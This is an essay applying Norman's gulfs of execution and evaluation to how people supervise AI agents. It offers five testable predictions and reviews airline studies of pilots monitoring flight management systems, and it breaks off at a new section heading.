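# Gulfs of execution and evaluation in the human oversight of AI agents

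## The two gulfs and what they predict about supervising an agent

The terms "gulf of execution" and "gulf of evaluation" come from human–computer interaction. The gulf of execution is the distance between what a person wants and the actions or instructions the system accepts. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between the system's state and the person's judgement of whether that state meets the goal. In *Cognitive Engineering* (1986), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman built an account of human action around the two gulfs, and designers have used them since to work out why people get stuck with a machine.

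Norman was writing mainly about people who operate a machine themselves. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or files. Once someone sets the goal, the agent does the work, and the person's remaining job is oversight, which means monitoring the work, finding its errors, and stopping or correcting it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that today's agents give people almost no means of doing this job well. If the two gulfs explain this problem, they should also predict which errors people miss and which they catch, and the predictions have to be specific enough to be proven wrong.

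### Goals in the head, variables in the machine

Norman starts by observing that people think of their goals in psychological terms, such as a comfortable bath or a letter that looks right, while machines have physical variables and controls that seldom correspond to those goals. Someone running a bath cares about the water's temperature and total flow, but the two taps control the hot and cold water separately. Total flow is the sum of the two flows, and temperature depends on their ratio, so making the bath hotter at the same total flow means opening the hot tap further while partly closing the cold one.

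His longer example is his own refrigerator, which had a freezer compartment, a fresh-food compartment, and a labelled control for each. He found this seemingly easy arrangement almost impossible to use. The controls interacted, so neither label reliably described what its control did. An instruction plate listed settings as pairs of letters and numbers (B and 8–9 for the coldest fresh food, for instance) and specified a 24-hour wait for the temperatures to settle.

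In symbols, let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be the two controls, $V_1$ the temperature of the freezer and $V_2$ the temperature of the fresh food. Then

$$V_1 = f(M_1, M_2), \qquad V_2 = g(M_1, M_2),$$

and the state of the whole machine is a further function of both, $S = h(V_1, V_2)$. An owner who wants a colder freezer and unfrozen milk has to work backwards from the temperatures to the settings without knowing $f$ or $g$, and every trial costs a day. By the time the result is in, the owner may not remember which way the knob went, so correction turns into guesswork. Norman suspected that the machine had one cooling unit and one thermostat, with one control setting the thermostat and the other dividing the cold air between the compartments. A plate that explained this, he thought, would probably have made the thing workable.

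### Seven stages and three models

In a footnote, Norman credits his colleagues Jim Hollan and Ed Hutchins with the image of a gulf that user and designer must bridge. The gulf of execution runs from the goal to the machine, and the gulf of evaluation runs from the machine back to the goal.

He divides the round trip into seven stages. A person sets a goal, forms an intention, specifies the action, executes it, perceives the state of the system, interprets that state, and evaluates it against the goal. The intention is the decision to act to reach the goal, and specifying the action means working out which operations on which controls will carry out the intention. Perceiving pairs with executing, interpreting with specifying, and evaluating with forming the intention.

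Norman offered all this as an approximation. In earlier papers he had counted four stages, he doubted that clean, separable stages exist at all, and he expected people to skip some, repeat others and take them out of order. So two careful readers using the stages to diagnose a failure may well assign it to adjacent stages, though they should find it easier to agree on which gulf it belongs to.

The chapter's second long example is about writing a letter on a 1980s word processor. The writer prints a draft, decides that it does not look right, and forms a first intention, to improve its appearance, without yet knowing how. After some thought, the writer forms a second intention, to replace the indented paragraphs with block paragraphs, and then a third, to change every ".pp" in the source file to ".sp". Now the writer can type something. But the screen shows source code, so the writer must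 form and carry out a fourth intention, to format the file, before seeing whether the letter looks better.

Evaluating a result can require a further intention and action, with another gulf of execution to cross. Someone who wants to know whether a program works has to run it, and a reader checking a figure in a report has to find the source document and look it up. People can fail at these checks in the same ways they fail at other tasks.

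In Norman's view, an idea of how the system works helps people cross the gulfs. He distinguishes the design model, which is the designer's conception of the system, from the user's model, which is the user's own conception. The designer cannot give the design model directly to the user. The user builds a model only from the system image, which is everything the system presents, such as controls, displays, manuals and error messages. The refrigerator's plate and labels gave a poor system image, so its owner formed a model that did not work.

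Two of his remarks on this subject apply strongly to agents. He thought that people need a model of the system mainly while learning and when something has gone wrong, and can otherwise rely on habit. A supervisor looking for an agent's errors therefore needs such a model. He also thought a coherent model was much easier to convey for a specialised tool than for a general one. His example of success was the spreadsheet, because it matched the way accountants already thought. He called conveying a model complex and "perhaps undoable" for a general-purpose system with a nearly unlimited range of uses. An agent that accepts any request in plain language fits that description closely.

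### Semantic and articulatory distance

Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, measure each gulf by two distances. Semantic distance lies between what the user has in mind and what the interface's expressions can mean. Articulatory distance lies between an expression's meaning and its physical form. In the gulf of execution, the user crosses the semantic distance by forming an intention, then the articulatory distance by specifying an action. In the gulf of evaluation, the user crosses the articulatory distance by interpreting the display, then the semantic distance by evaluating the result.

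Their water tank example shows the difference between semantic and articulatory distance. An operator wants to control how fast the level in a tank rises, but the display shows only the current level. To work out the rate, the operator has to watch the meter for a while, remember the readings and subtract. Displaying the rate itself shortens the semantic distance, because the rate is what the operator wants to control. Showing the rate as a moving graph instead of a column of numbers would shorten the articulatory distance, because the graph would carry the same meaning but be quicker to read.

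Practice does not shorten either distance. Hutchins and colleagues quote an expert in the text editor vi who thinks "delete that word" and watches the fingers type the command. The command is still arbitrary, but the expert no longer notices translating the thought into it. A supervisor with long experience of one agent might likewise feel that its reports are transparent, but that feeling would be poor evidence that they are.

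The same article contrasts two ways of building an interface. In a model world, the objects of interest are on the screen and the user acts on them directly, for example by dragging a file to move it. In a conversation, the user and the system exchange descriptions of a world the user can't see. Hutchins and colleagues thought conversation was better for abstract and repetitive work, but they noted the drawback that the user handles only statements about things, not the things themselves. Agents have brought back the conversational interface. When an agent reports that it has booked a seat, the user sees the report and not the booking itself.

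### What Norman said about supervision

Most of the 1986 chapter is about operating a machine, but parts of it are about monitoring one. Norman points out that a person monitoring a complex process starts from an event rather than a goal. An indicator drifts out of range or an alarm goes off, and the person has to diagnose what happened, form a goal in response, and act. The person then evaluates both whether the response worked and whether the original diagnosis was right.

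He says that delay can severely impede evaluation, because the user may forget the details of the intentions or actions. He also names a "problem of level". Outcomes come at several levels, and a person must match them with intentions at the corresponding levels, but the usual displays did not help with this. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives a current example, in which a user who approves an agent's high-level plan cannot catch a low-level argument error, a wrong value that the agent passes to one of its tools. For instance, the plan may be sound but the booking may still be for the wrong day.

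Norman also warned about overautomation, where a powerful system can make the user a passive observer who no longer controls which operations take place or how. He criticized weak tools too, because they leave the user too much of the gulf to cross. The chapter does not settle how much intelligence a tool should have.

Three years later, Norman (1989) argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* that the amount of automation mattered less than its lack of feedback. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot corrected for the pull to the right until it reached its limit, and by then the crew had no time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control. Norman asks the reader to imagine that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead. The first officer would probably have mentioned the growing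 correction well before reaching the limit. The flying is automatic from the captain's perspective in both cases, but the difference is whether anyone tells the captain about the growing correction.

### A train ticket, stage by stage

Suppose a traveller has a meeting in Edinburgh at eleven on Tuesday, but it may move to Wednesday. The traveller asks an agent to book the cheapest train that arrives in time. The table compares the seven stages when the traveller books by hand and when the traveller uses the agent.

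| Stage | By hand | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Set a goal | Be at the meeting, spend little, stay able to change the day | The traveller's, unchanged |
| Form an intention | Choose a train and a type of ticket | Divided: the traveller decides what to ask for, the agent picks the train and the fare |
| Specify the action | Work out which fields, menus and fare names to use | The agent's, once the traveller has put the request into words |
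| Execute the action | Type, click, pay | The agent's, perhaps with a pause for approval of the payment |
| Perceive the state | See every page as it changes | The agent reads the pages; the traveller sees a summary, a trace or a confirmation |
| Interpret the state | Learn that the cheapest fare allows no changes | The traveller's, often from the agent's own description |
| Evaluate against the goal | Decide whether this ticket will do | The traveller's |

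The agent now carries out most of the steps between setting the goal and judging the result. The traveller still does both of those, but has different evidence to judge by. Booking by hand, the traveller would have seen the page that marks the cheap fare as fixed, and would have unticked a box for travel insurance. With the agent, the traveller doesn't see those pages and instead gets a summary or a trace, which is the record of steps, reasons and screenshots that an agent shows its user. The traveller formed only the topmost intention, unlike the writer of the letter, who formed every intermediate one and could check each of them.

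Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, think this change calls for new gulfs. Users of ordinary software invoke an operation, while users of modern AI describe an outcome and leave the operations to the system. They propose a specification gulf (agreeing on what the system should do), a process gulf (understanding and steering how it does it) and a validation gulf (verifying and understanding the result). In their mapping, specification corresponds most closely to execution and validation to evaluation, while process spans both. The two older terms are still adequate if we remember that an instruction can be easy to type and still omit part of what the person wants, as the traveller's request omitted the possible move to Wednesday.

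The seven stages describe only the user, not the agent. The teaching slides *the interaction* note that the model concentrates on the user's view of the interface. It doesn't explain why an agent picks a bad train, but it helps explain whether the traveller finds out and what the traveller can do next.

### Five predictions

1. Most missed errors arise on the evaluation side. Taken literally this could never be false, because missing an error is a failure of evaluation by definition. It becomes a real claim if one counts every error that survives into the finished work and asks where the supervisor's part first went wrong. A traveller who never mentioned Wednesday failed at execution, since the request did not carry the goal. A traveller who asked for a changeable ticket, received a fixed one and did not notice failed at evaluation. The account expects unnoticed departures to outnumber faulty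 requests, because the agent has taken over most of execution and the person must judge steps that somebody else chose. This is far from a safe bet. Terry and colleagues stress how hard it is to state an outcome completely in natural language, and a beginner may not know what to ask for or what a good result would look like, a difficulty that later writers named the gulf of envisioning.

2. Supervisors miss changes they did not command more often than changes they did. Evaluation compares a state with an intention. Where the person formed no intention there is nothing to compare the state with, and little reason to look. The traveller asked for a Tuesday and will glance at the date; the insurance can sit on the receipt for weeks. The 747's autopilot made corrections nobody had asked for one by one, and the crew did not know of them. The same should hold when a system changes its own mode,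 the setting that determines what the same input will do. A fair test has to match commanded and uncommanded changes for visibility, since the uncommanded ones also tend to appear in smaller print.

3. Delay between instruction and inspection raises misses. This comes straight from the refrigerator. A traveller who looks at the booking an hour later still knows why the early train mattered, and one who looks on Monday night may not. With agents, a long wait usually means a long run, and a long run leaves more to inspect, so a study that merely compared short jobs with long ones would mix up forgetting with sheer volume. The clean comparison keeps the work the same and varies only the wait.

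4. Showing the state in terms of the user's goal helps, while showing more of the machine's process does not. The water tank supports the claim about goals: "arrives 10.40, cannot be changed" is to the traveller what the rate of rise is to the operator. The claim about process rests on a warning in Norman's chapter that extra information, added to aid evaluation, can distract people and make it harder for them to choose what to do. Of the five predictions this one looks the most exposed. Terry and colleagues expect people to find it useful to audit a process, much as one checks one's working. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study of 22 professional analysts who began checking AI-generated analyses by asking what the tool had done, and turned to whether the result made sense once something looked off. If experts pick up their first clue from the procedure,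 the prediction is wrong for experts. Even the remark Norman wanted from the cockpit, about correcting more and more, is a report on process, though a single sentence chosen for its bearing on the flight and a long way from a full log.

5. People who see an error still fail to correct it when they cannot foresee or undo the effect of a correction. Spotting the error puts the supervisor back on the near edge of the gulf of execution with a new intention and no obvious action. The refrigerator's owner knew well enough that a temperature was wrong. A traveller who tells the agent to fix the ticket cannot be sure whether it will exchange the booking, buy another one, or cancel the original without a refund. Hutchins and colleagues list rapid, reversible operations with visible effects among the defining features of direct manipulation, and Terry and colleagues use the word feedforward for an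 interface that communicates what an action will do before the user takes it. They want users to be able to confirm the system's reading of a request in advance wherever its actions are costly, bear on safety or cannot be undone. Timing enters here as well. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) denies that a person in the loop exercises meaningful control if that person gets the wrong evidence or arrives after the consequential change, and someone who arrives late may see the error with perfect clarity.

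### What would count against the account

If people still miss errors when the system shows the relevant state legibly and makes correction easy, that casts serious doubt on the account. Researchers have to define those conditions beforehand. Otherwise a defender of the account could explain away any missed error by deciding afterwards that the state was not legible.

One of Norman's own examples comes from a voluntary safety report from 1987. The second officer of an airliner at 35,000 feet noticed that fuel was falling in tank 3, although he was feeding all three engines from tank 2. Fuel was streaming from the wing, and the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. The autopilot had been keeping it level by turning the control wheel. All three crew members could see the wheel, but none had remarked on it. Norman concedes that the feedback was available and that nobody attended to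 it properly. In an informal repeat in a NASA simulator, the second officer missed the wheel again, though he had read the report of the original incident. The analysis afterwards put this down to the wheel being a poor cue. That may be right, but the explanation is tempting because almost any failure can be blamed on a poor cue.

A stricter rule would count a state as shown and legible if people with the same display can say, when asked directly, whether the goal is met. It would count a correction as easy if it takes one step, the interface shows its effect beforehand, and the user can reverse it. By that rule, the fuel leak is some evidence against the account, because once the odd fuel reading gave the captain a reason to look, he noticed the turned wheel and drew the right conclusion from it.

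Some misses are not evidence for or against the prediction. Hutchins and colleagues caution that a direct interface does not make a task easy, because the difficulties of the subject would remain even if the interface vanished. A traveller who does not know that some fares exclude peak trains will accept an invalid ticket however clearly the screen states its conditions.

### Three rival explanations

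Complacency is reduced checking of a system that has usually been right. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that operators of industrial processes will not monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. She added that even a highly motivated person can watch for only about half an hour when very little happens. In a later essay on self-driving cars, Norman argues that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because supervisors learn to expect it to work. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related problem among users of agents, approval fatigue, in which people get so many permission requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Complacency should depend on the supervisor's experience with the system. If two supervisors have the same screen but only one has just seen a hundred good runs, that one should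 check less. The two gulfs do not predict this difference.

The out-of-the-loop explanation attributes poor supervision to a loss of awareness caused by what the person was doing beforehand. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only watched lacks that feel, and their manual and diagnostic skills have faded. Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialist rules. Low situation awareness, or a poor grasp of the task's current state, was associated with slower decisions after the system failed. They judged that the most likely cause of the lost awareness was the shift from active to passive processing, and found that the level of control people kept was a major factor in limiting it. If this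 explanation is right, a person who did part of the work will catch more than a person who did none, even if both see the same display. Delay should cause harm under both this explanation and the gulfs, so evidence for the third prediction will not show which is right.

The remaining rival is a rational refusal to pay the cost of checking, and it supposes no lapse at all. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives it a precise form. Let $q$ be the chance that a piece of work contains a defect, $\kappa$ the average number of minutes it takes to find a defect that is there, $R$ the minutes needed to repair it, and $c$ the minutes it will cost later if nobody finds it. Suppose that $V$ minutes of checking find an existing defect with probability $1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$. Another minute is worth spending as long as it saves more than a minute of expected trouble, and that stops being true at

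$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}, \qquad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}.$$

Checking is not worthwhile when the error rate is below $q^\dagger$. With $\kappa = 5$, $R = 10$ and $c = 600$, this threshold is about 0.85%, so work that is wrong one time in ten warrants about 12 minutes of checking, and work that is wrong one time in two hundred warrants none. The model also implies that, as long as checking is worthwhile, a better agent saves a well-informed checker time, but defects still get through at the rate $q^\dagger$.

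All of this depends on the checker's belief about $q$. Someone who thinks the agent is more reliable than it is will be, in Lijo's phrase, "faster and worse". His experiment used AI reviewers, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't establish it in people. A reviewer told that errors were ten times rarer than they were checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. For people, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which participants engaged more with an AI's output when verification took less effort or when the consequences of an error became more salient. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who learn the truth about the AI only when they verify, and otherwise get a noisy signal that leans towards optimism. A person who stops checking because of a mistaken belief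 would then have little chance to correct it, and an observer would find it hard to tell that person from a complacent one.

Rational refusal is also the rival explanation hardest to separate from the gulfs, because $\kappa$ is very nearly the width of the gulf of evaluation measured in minutes. Both explanations predict that a display in the user's own terms will help, since it makes defects quicker to find, so its success would not favour either. Raising the stakes without changing the screen should distinguish them. People who had been skipping checks because they weren't worth the time would spend longer and catch more. If the relevant state is missing from the screen, or shown in a form people cannot read, they will find very little in the extra time.

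## Airline pilots and the flight management system

Airline pilots were supervising machines that act on their own long before AI agents came into use. They train on one type of aircraft at a time and must pass a simulator test on it, so if they still lose track of what the automation is doing, the reason is unlikely to be that they are unfamiliar with computers in general. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) brings together three studies of the flight management system on the Boeing 737-300: a survey of pilots, observations of crews in training, and a simulator experiment.

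### How the system flies, and where it shows its mode

A flight management system steers an airliner along a route that the pilots have entered and controls its height and speed. Pilots instruct it in two places. Each pilot has a control display unit, a keyboard with a small screen, for typing the whole plan as a sequence of points, heights and speeds. A mode control panel between the pilots has knobs and buttons for setting a single value, such as a heading or an altitude, and for choosing the mode the system will use to reach it.

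The mode determines how much the system does without further input from the pilots. In vertical navigation mode (VNAV), it follows the plan the pilots typed in, climbing or descending to each target in turn. In Level Change mode, it goes to the altitude set on the panel and stays there until a pilot changes the target or the mode. Pilots had at least five ways of changing altitude, at different levels of automation.

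The system also changes mode on its own. When a climbing aircraft reaches its target altitude, the system switches from the climb mode to one that holds the altitude, and a pilot who wants to go higher has to engage a climb mode again. Other changes protect the aircraft. If a pilot selects a fixed rate of climb so steep that the airspeed leaves the safe range, the system abandons that rate and switches to Level Change. The rate of climb can then change sharply without any new input from the pilots.

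Abbreviations on the attitude indicator, the display of pitch and bank in front of each pilot, show which modes are active. Pitch, roll and the automatic throttle have separate entries. The modes' target values appear elsewhere, some in the panel's windows and some on pages of the control display unit that the pilot has to call up. In *The integrated mode management interface*, Hutchins describes the same division on the newest Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Airbus airliners of the time, where pilots select a mode with switches on a control panel and read the result on a separate annunciator.

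The Flight Safety Foundation wants pilots to be able to answer three questions at any moment: what they told the aircraft to do, whether it is doing that, and what they planned for it to do next. To answer them from the cockpit displays, a pilot has to combine abbreviations, numbers and a map, and know how each mode behaves.

### Surprises on the line and in training

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots of the 737-300 at one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds of them agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Among pilots who had already flown a "glass cockpit", one with screens in place of most dials, 42% reported surprises, compared with 72% of those who had not. With so few replies, pilots who had incidents to report may be over-represented, so their descriptions of those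 incidents are more useful than the percentages.

Many of those incidents belong to the gulf of execution. In 54 reports, pilots had trouble entering data, largely because the airline used three slightly different versions of the software, which required the same height restriction in different formats. The message "Invalid Entry" did not help pilots find the right format. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that no pilot had commanded, most often the switch to Level Change. A further 38 concerned the logic of VNAV. Pilots could not picture the path it calculated, so they could not anticipate it.

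Survey respondents can report only what they noticed. A rejected entry is obvious at once, but a pilot who never notices a mode change can't report it. Comparing the 54 with the 28 therefore doesn't show that most errors arise in execution.

In one report, a crew's problem began in the gulf of execution and continued in the gulf of evaluation. The crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000, and they did not change the cruise altitude in the control display unit. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and its speed dropped from 280 knots to 190. By the time the crew had worked out why, the aircraft had to descend at 6,000 feet a minute to regain its path, which set off an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft to its speed limit.

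Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, call such an event an automation surprise, because the crew is surprised by something the automation does or fails to do. In their experience, crews seldom discover the underlying misunderstanding from the displays and usually learn of it when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then, they may have little time to recover.

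The training observations help explain the misunderstandings. Sarter watched ten crews in fifteen simulator sessions as they moved to the 737-300. At first they had trouble with data formats and with finding the right page. Those problems almost disappeared, and by the last three sessions the errors and questions were about how the modes worked and affected one another. Pilots quickly learned the recipes that the training gave them for particular tasks. But a pilot who could describe what the automatic throttle does in a normal takeoff would struggle to work out what that meant for an aborted one. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, meaning facts that people can recite but fail to apply.

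### Twenty pilots from Los Angeles to San Francisco

For the experiment, Sarter and Woods built these weak points into a single flight. Twenty airline pilots each flew for about 60 minutes from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had line experience on the aircraft, averaging about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits, and six were about to finish this stage of their transition training. An instructor sat in the other seat and acted as air traffic control. An observer sat behind them, recorded what the pilot did and introduced failures.

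To create the problems they wanted to study, the researchers gave clearances that forced mode changes, made a landing signal fail, and set a thrust marker to the wrong value. In quiet stretches, they also asked the pilot what the system would do next or how to handle an event there was no time to simulate.

Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine work such as changing the route, flying a holding pattern, setting up an instrument approach or entering height restrictions. On seven other tasks, more than 14 showed deficiencies.

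| Task | What the pilots knew |
|---|---|
| Abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on | 4 of 20 gave the full procedure |
| Predict the mode display during the takeoff run | 5 expected both main indications, 12 expected one, 3 neither |
| Say when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 knew the altitude |
| Leave the approach mode once it is following the landing beams | 3 knew all three methods, 7 knew none |
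| Explain how the system controls speed in two kinds of VNAV descent | 9 knew it for one kind, 8 for the other |
| Say where each of those descents ends | 12 knew it for one kind, 9 for the other |
| Say what follows if the glideslope signal fails | 54% knew for a failure above 1,500 feet, 15% for one below |

The percentages in the last row fit a group of 13 better than one of 20, so some pilots probably did not answer that question.

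### Stopping at 40 knots

Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon it at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. During takeoff, the pilot pushes the thrust levers part of the way and presses a button, and the autothrottle moves them forward to takeoff thrust. The mode display reads N1, the engine speed used to measure thrust. Up to 64 knots, the autothrottle keeps driving the levers towards takeoff thrust. At 64 knots, the display changes to THR HOLD and the autothrottle stops moving the levers, which then stay wherever the pilot puts them.

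At 80 knots, pulling the thrust levers back is therefore enough to keep thrust low. At 40 knots, the pilot must also disconnect the autothrottle, which still has its target and will otherwise push the levers forward again while the pilot is trying to stop. This is because the autothrottle mode changes automatically a few seconds into the takeoff run.

Sixteen of the 20 pilots answered "Throttles back, reversers, and manual brakes" and left out disconnecting the autothrottle. When the researchers asked directly whether they would also disconnect it, three realised they had missed the step. Two more were unsure and said they would hold the levers back just in case. Four pilots included the step from the start, but one of them thought it was standard procedure and did not know what would happen without it, so only three gave the right answer and understood it.

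In terms of the seven stages, these pilots had the right goal and intention but specified the wrong action, which puts the error in the gulf of execution. No display could have corrected it at that moment, because they were answering a question about a hypothetical abort. In a real abort, the levers would have moved forward under the pilot's hand, and some of the sixteen might have caught the mistake that way.

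The approach mode caused a similar difficulty. In this mode, the aircraft follows two radio beams towards the runway, the localizer for direction and the glideslope for descent. The researchers asked pilots how to leave the mode if air traffic control suddenly wanted a new heading and altitude because of other traffic. Pilots can do this by pressing the go-around buttons, retuning a radio, or switching off the autopilot and both flight directors (the guidance bars on the attitude indicator). Fourteen pilots suggested at least one method that would not have worked, most often pressing the approach button a second time. Six survey reports came from pilots who could not get out of the mode in flight when they needed to, and one crew ended up switching off all the automation.

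### A missing pointer and an unpressed button

The researchers cut the glideslope signal at about 3,000 feet on the final descent to test what pilots noticed. The glideslope pointer and guidance bars vanished from the attitude indicator, the only warning flag appeared on a standby instrument, and the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. Some pilots took several minutes to realise that anything was wrong, although they were looking directly at the display. The researchers did not measure the delays precisely, but they concluded that removing something from a screen is a poor way to signal a fault.

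Pilots also entered a new target and then forgot to engage a mode that would act on it. The six trainees did this nine times in total, and the 14 experienced pilots did it twice. In ten of the eleven cases, the missing mode was VNAV or its sideways counterpart, LNAV. The buttons for both are on the mode control panel, away from the keyboard where pilots enter the target. Sarter and Woods suggest that these pilots were treating the system like a colleague, who would understand a new altitude as an instruction to fly to it.

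Line experience clearly helped pilots engage modes, but on the knowledge questions and set tasks it made a major difference in only three cases, which did not include stopping at 40 knots. Experience also affected which method pilots chose. For an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, 79% of the experienced pilots reprogrammed VNAV, while 83% of the trainees used Level Change. The experienced pilots said that they had time to type at that height. They also said that switching between VNAV and a simpler mode made it harder to keep track of the active modes and targets, so their choice depended partly on how easily they could follow the result.

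Sarter and Woods conclude that the trainees tended to use the highest level of automation whatever the situation. Their data do not support this, because most trainees chose the more automated method on only one of the three tasks for which the study compared preferences.

### The Airbus A320

Sarter and Woods later also collected automation surprises from Airbus A320 pilots to find out whether a newer aircraft with more independent automation caused the same problems. An A320 had already crashed at Bangalore in 1990 after its crew lost track of which mode the automation was in.

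During the approach, the pilot selected a lower altitude. Usually that only sets a target, and the pilot then pulls the altitude knob to start the descent. But the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target and had automatically entered a mode for capturing that altitude. In that mode, selecting a lower altitude also engages "open descent", in which the engines go to idle and the system lowers the nose to hold the speed, ignoring any height limits in the typed plan. The aircraft descended far too fast. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

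Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know how close the aircraft was to its old target. The pilot did not expect the mode to change, so had little reason to study the mode display and missed the change. The prediction about uncommanded changes rests on the same reasoning, but in this case the pilot's own input triggered the change. Woods and Sarter call this an indirect mode change, because the system determines the new mode from the pilot's input, its own logic and the state of the flight.

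Sarter and Woods also describe a glass cockpit in which a single window showed either vertical speed or angle of descent, depending on the display mode. "Two thousand five hundred feet" and "two point five degrees" are hard to confuse when spoken, but they looked almost the same on the display. This is a clear example of articulatory distance, because the form of the number gives almost no clue to its meaning.

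### Looking and understanding on the 747-400

A pilot who misses a mode either did not look at the display or looked and drew no conclusion. Norman's stages distinguish these as failures of perceiving and interpreting, but neither the survey nor the 737 experiment could tell them apart. Randall Mumaw of Boeing, working with Sarter, Christopher Wickens and NASA's Ames Research Center, tried to separate them by recording pilots' eye movements. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) examines whether monitoring breaks down because pilots scan poorly or because they know too little about how the system behaves.

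Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, each flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator. Last-minute changes to the route and altitude took the aircraft out of VNAV, and the pilot had to restore it. The researchers also falsified the mode display at certain points to see who would notice. Afterwards, each pilot took a test on how the system works.

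The pilots watched basic values such as speed and altitude far more than the mode display. They often missed automatic mode changes, and often failed to check that a mode they had selected had engaged.

In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman describe a scenario that put the aircraft into VNAV ALT during the cruise. In this variant of VNAV, the aircraft will not start down at the planned point, so the pilot needed to restore the variant called VNAV PTH. Four of the 20 pilots did so in time. Nine of the other 16 had looked at the letters VNAV ALT and taken no action. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

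Failure to look can therefore explain at most seven of the 16 misses. In the other nine, Mumaw and Billman allow that the pilots may not have registered which variant was showing, or may have registered it without knowing what it implied. A pilot can look at a display while thinking about a radio message, and people can look straight at something they don't expect and fail to see it. An eye tracker can thus show that a pilot looked, but not whether the pilot then failed to perceive the variant or to interpret it. This seems to justify Norman's own doubt that the stages can be cleanly separated.

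Looking at a display also does little good unless the pilot has something to compare it with. For *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (2020), Mumaw, Billman and Feary interviewed ten highly experienced pilots about monitoring in difficult situations. In one case they worked through, a pilot enters an air pressure of 30.22 instead of 29.22, so the aircraft is 1,000 feet lower than its altimeter shows. Rereading the number may not expose the mistake, because 30.22 is an ordinary pressure. A crew that has followed the weather reports and written down a likely figure for the destination is much more likely to notice it.

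Pilots apparently have to teach themselves how to monitor a modern flight deck. Mumaw and colleagues had yet to hear a pilot say they had been trained in the best way to do it. Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, traces official concern about poor monitoring through reports from 1994, 1996 and 2013, but finds little data on how pilots divide their attention among the displays.

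### Poor feedback or poor coordination

Norman's argument that the problems with automation come from poor feedback, not from the amount of automation, reached a wider audience in 1990, when the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society* published it. Applied to the 747-400, it implies that the display should have told pilots what the machine's state meant for the flight, for example with "Will not descend" instead of "VNAV ALT", which only names the state.

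The strict rule for legibility partly supports Norman. Under that rule, a display is not legible if the pilot cannot say whether an aircraft in VNAV ALT will start its descent on time, even if the letters are sharp. The nine pilots who looked and did nothing are therefore not a clear case of people missing an error that the system had shown them properly.

Cranfield University's *How eye tracking technology could improve safety on the flight deck* describes a redesign in the spirit of Norman's argument. It keeps the mode abbreviations and adds green rectangles around the values that the automation is controlling, so pilots see what it is controlling as well as how. That shortens the semantic distance, but a pilot who saw a green rectangle around the altitude would still have to work out that the aircraft was going to miss its descent.

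In 1983, Woods and his colleague Erik Hollnagel proposed treating the people, machines, displays, procedures and training as one joint cognitive system, and studying how information and attention move through it. In this view, asking whether the pilot or the computer failed is a poor question, so Woods and Sarter describe automation surprises as breakdowns in coordination and reject both "human error" and "over-automation" as explanations. They find surprises most likely when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the pilot's understanding of the system has gaps, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

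Woods and Sarter cite Norman as an ally, and weak feedback is one of their three conditions. They differ from him mainly in their remedies. He argues for better displays. They want those too, but they would also reduce the number and complexity of modes and train pilots to manage the transitions between them. They consider requiring every member of the team, human or machine, to agree to an input before it takes effect, but point out that so much checking would defeat the purpose of sharing the work.

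Most of the evidence fits the wider view better. Poor feedback explains the missing glideslope pointer and the nine pilots who looked at VNAV ALT. It does not directly explain why sixteen pilots left a step out of a procedure they were describing from memory, or why an airline ran three versions of the software at once. Poor feedback may still have contributed indirectly to the omitted step, since pilots who can't see what a system is doing get few chances to correct their ideas about it.

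But this fit is weak evidence for the coordination view, because almost any failure that involves a person and a machine can count as a failure of coordination, and it is hard to think of a result that would refute the idea. Norman's claim is easier to refute, but none of these studies tested it, because none gave two groups of pilots different displays on the same flight. They also did not test a whole crew, since an instructor or experimenter filled the second seat in both simulators. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, notes that there is very little research on how two pilots monitor together.

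Norman's other claim, that the amount of automation does not matter, also needs some qualification. When time was short or the keyboard work became too complicated, pilots switched to the simpler modes on the panel. Training staff told Woods and Sarter that the most important thing to learn was "when to click it off". A system can automate a great deal without having many modes, but on these aircraft automation and the number of modes had increased together, and pilots coped by using less of both.

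### The first two predictions

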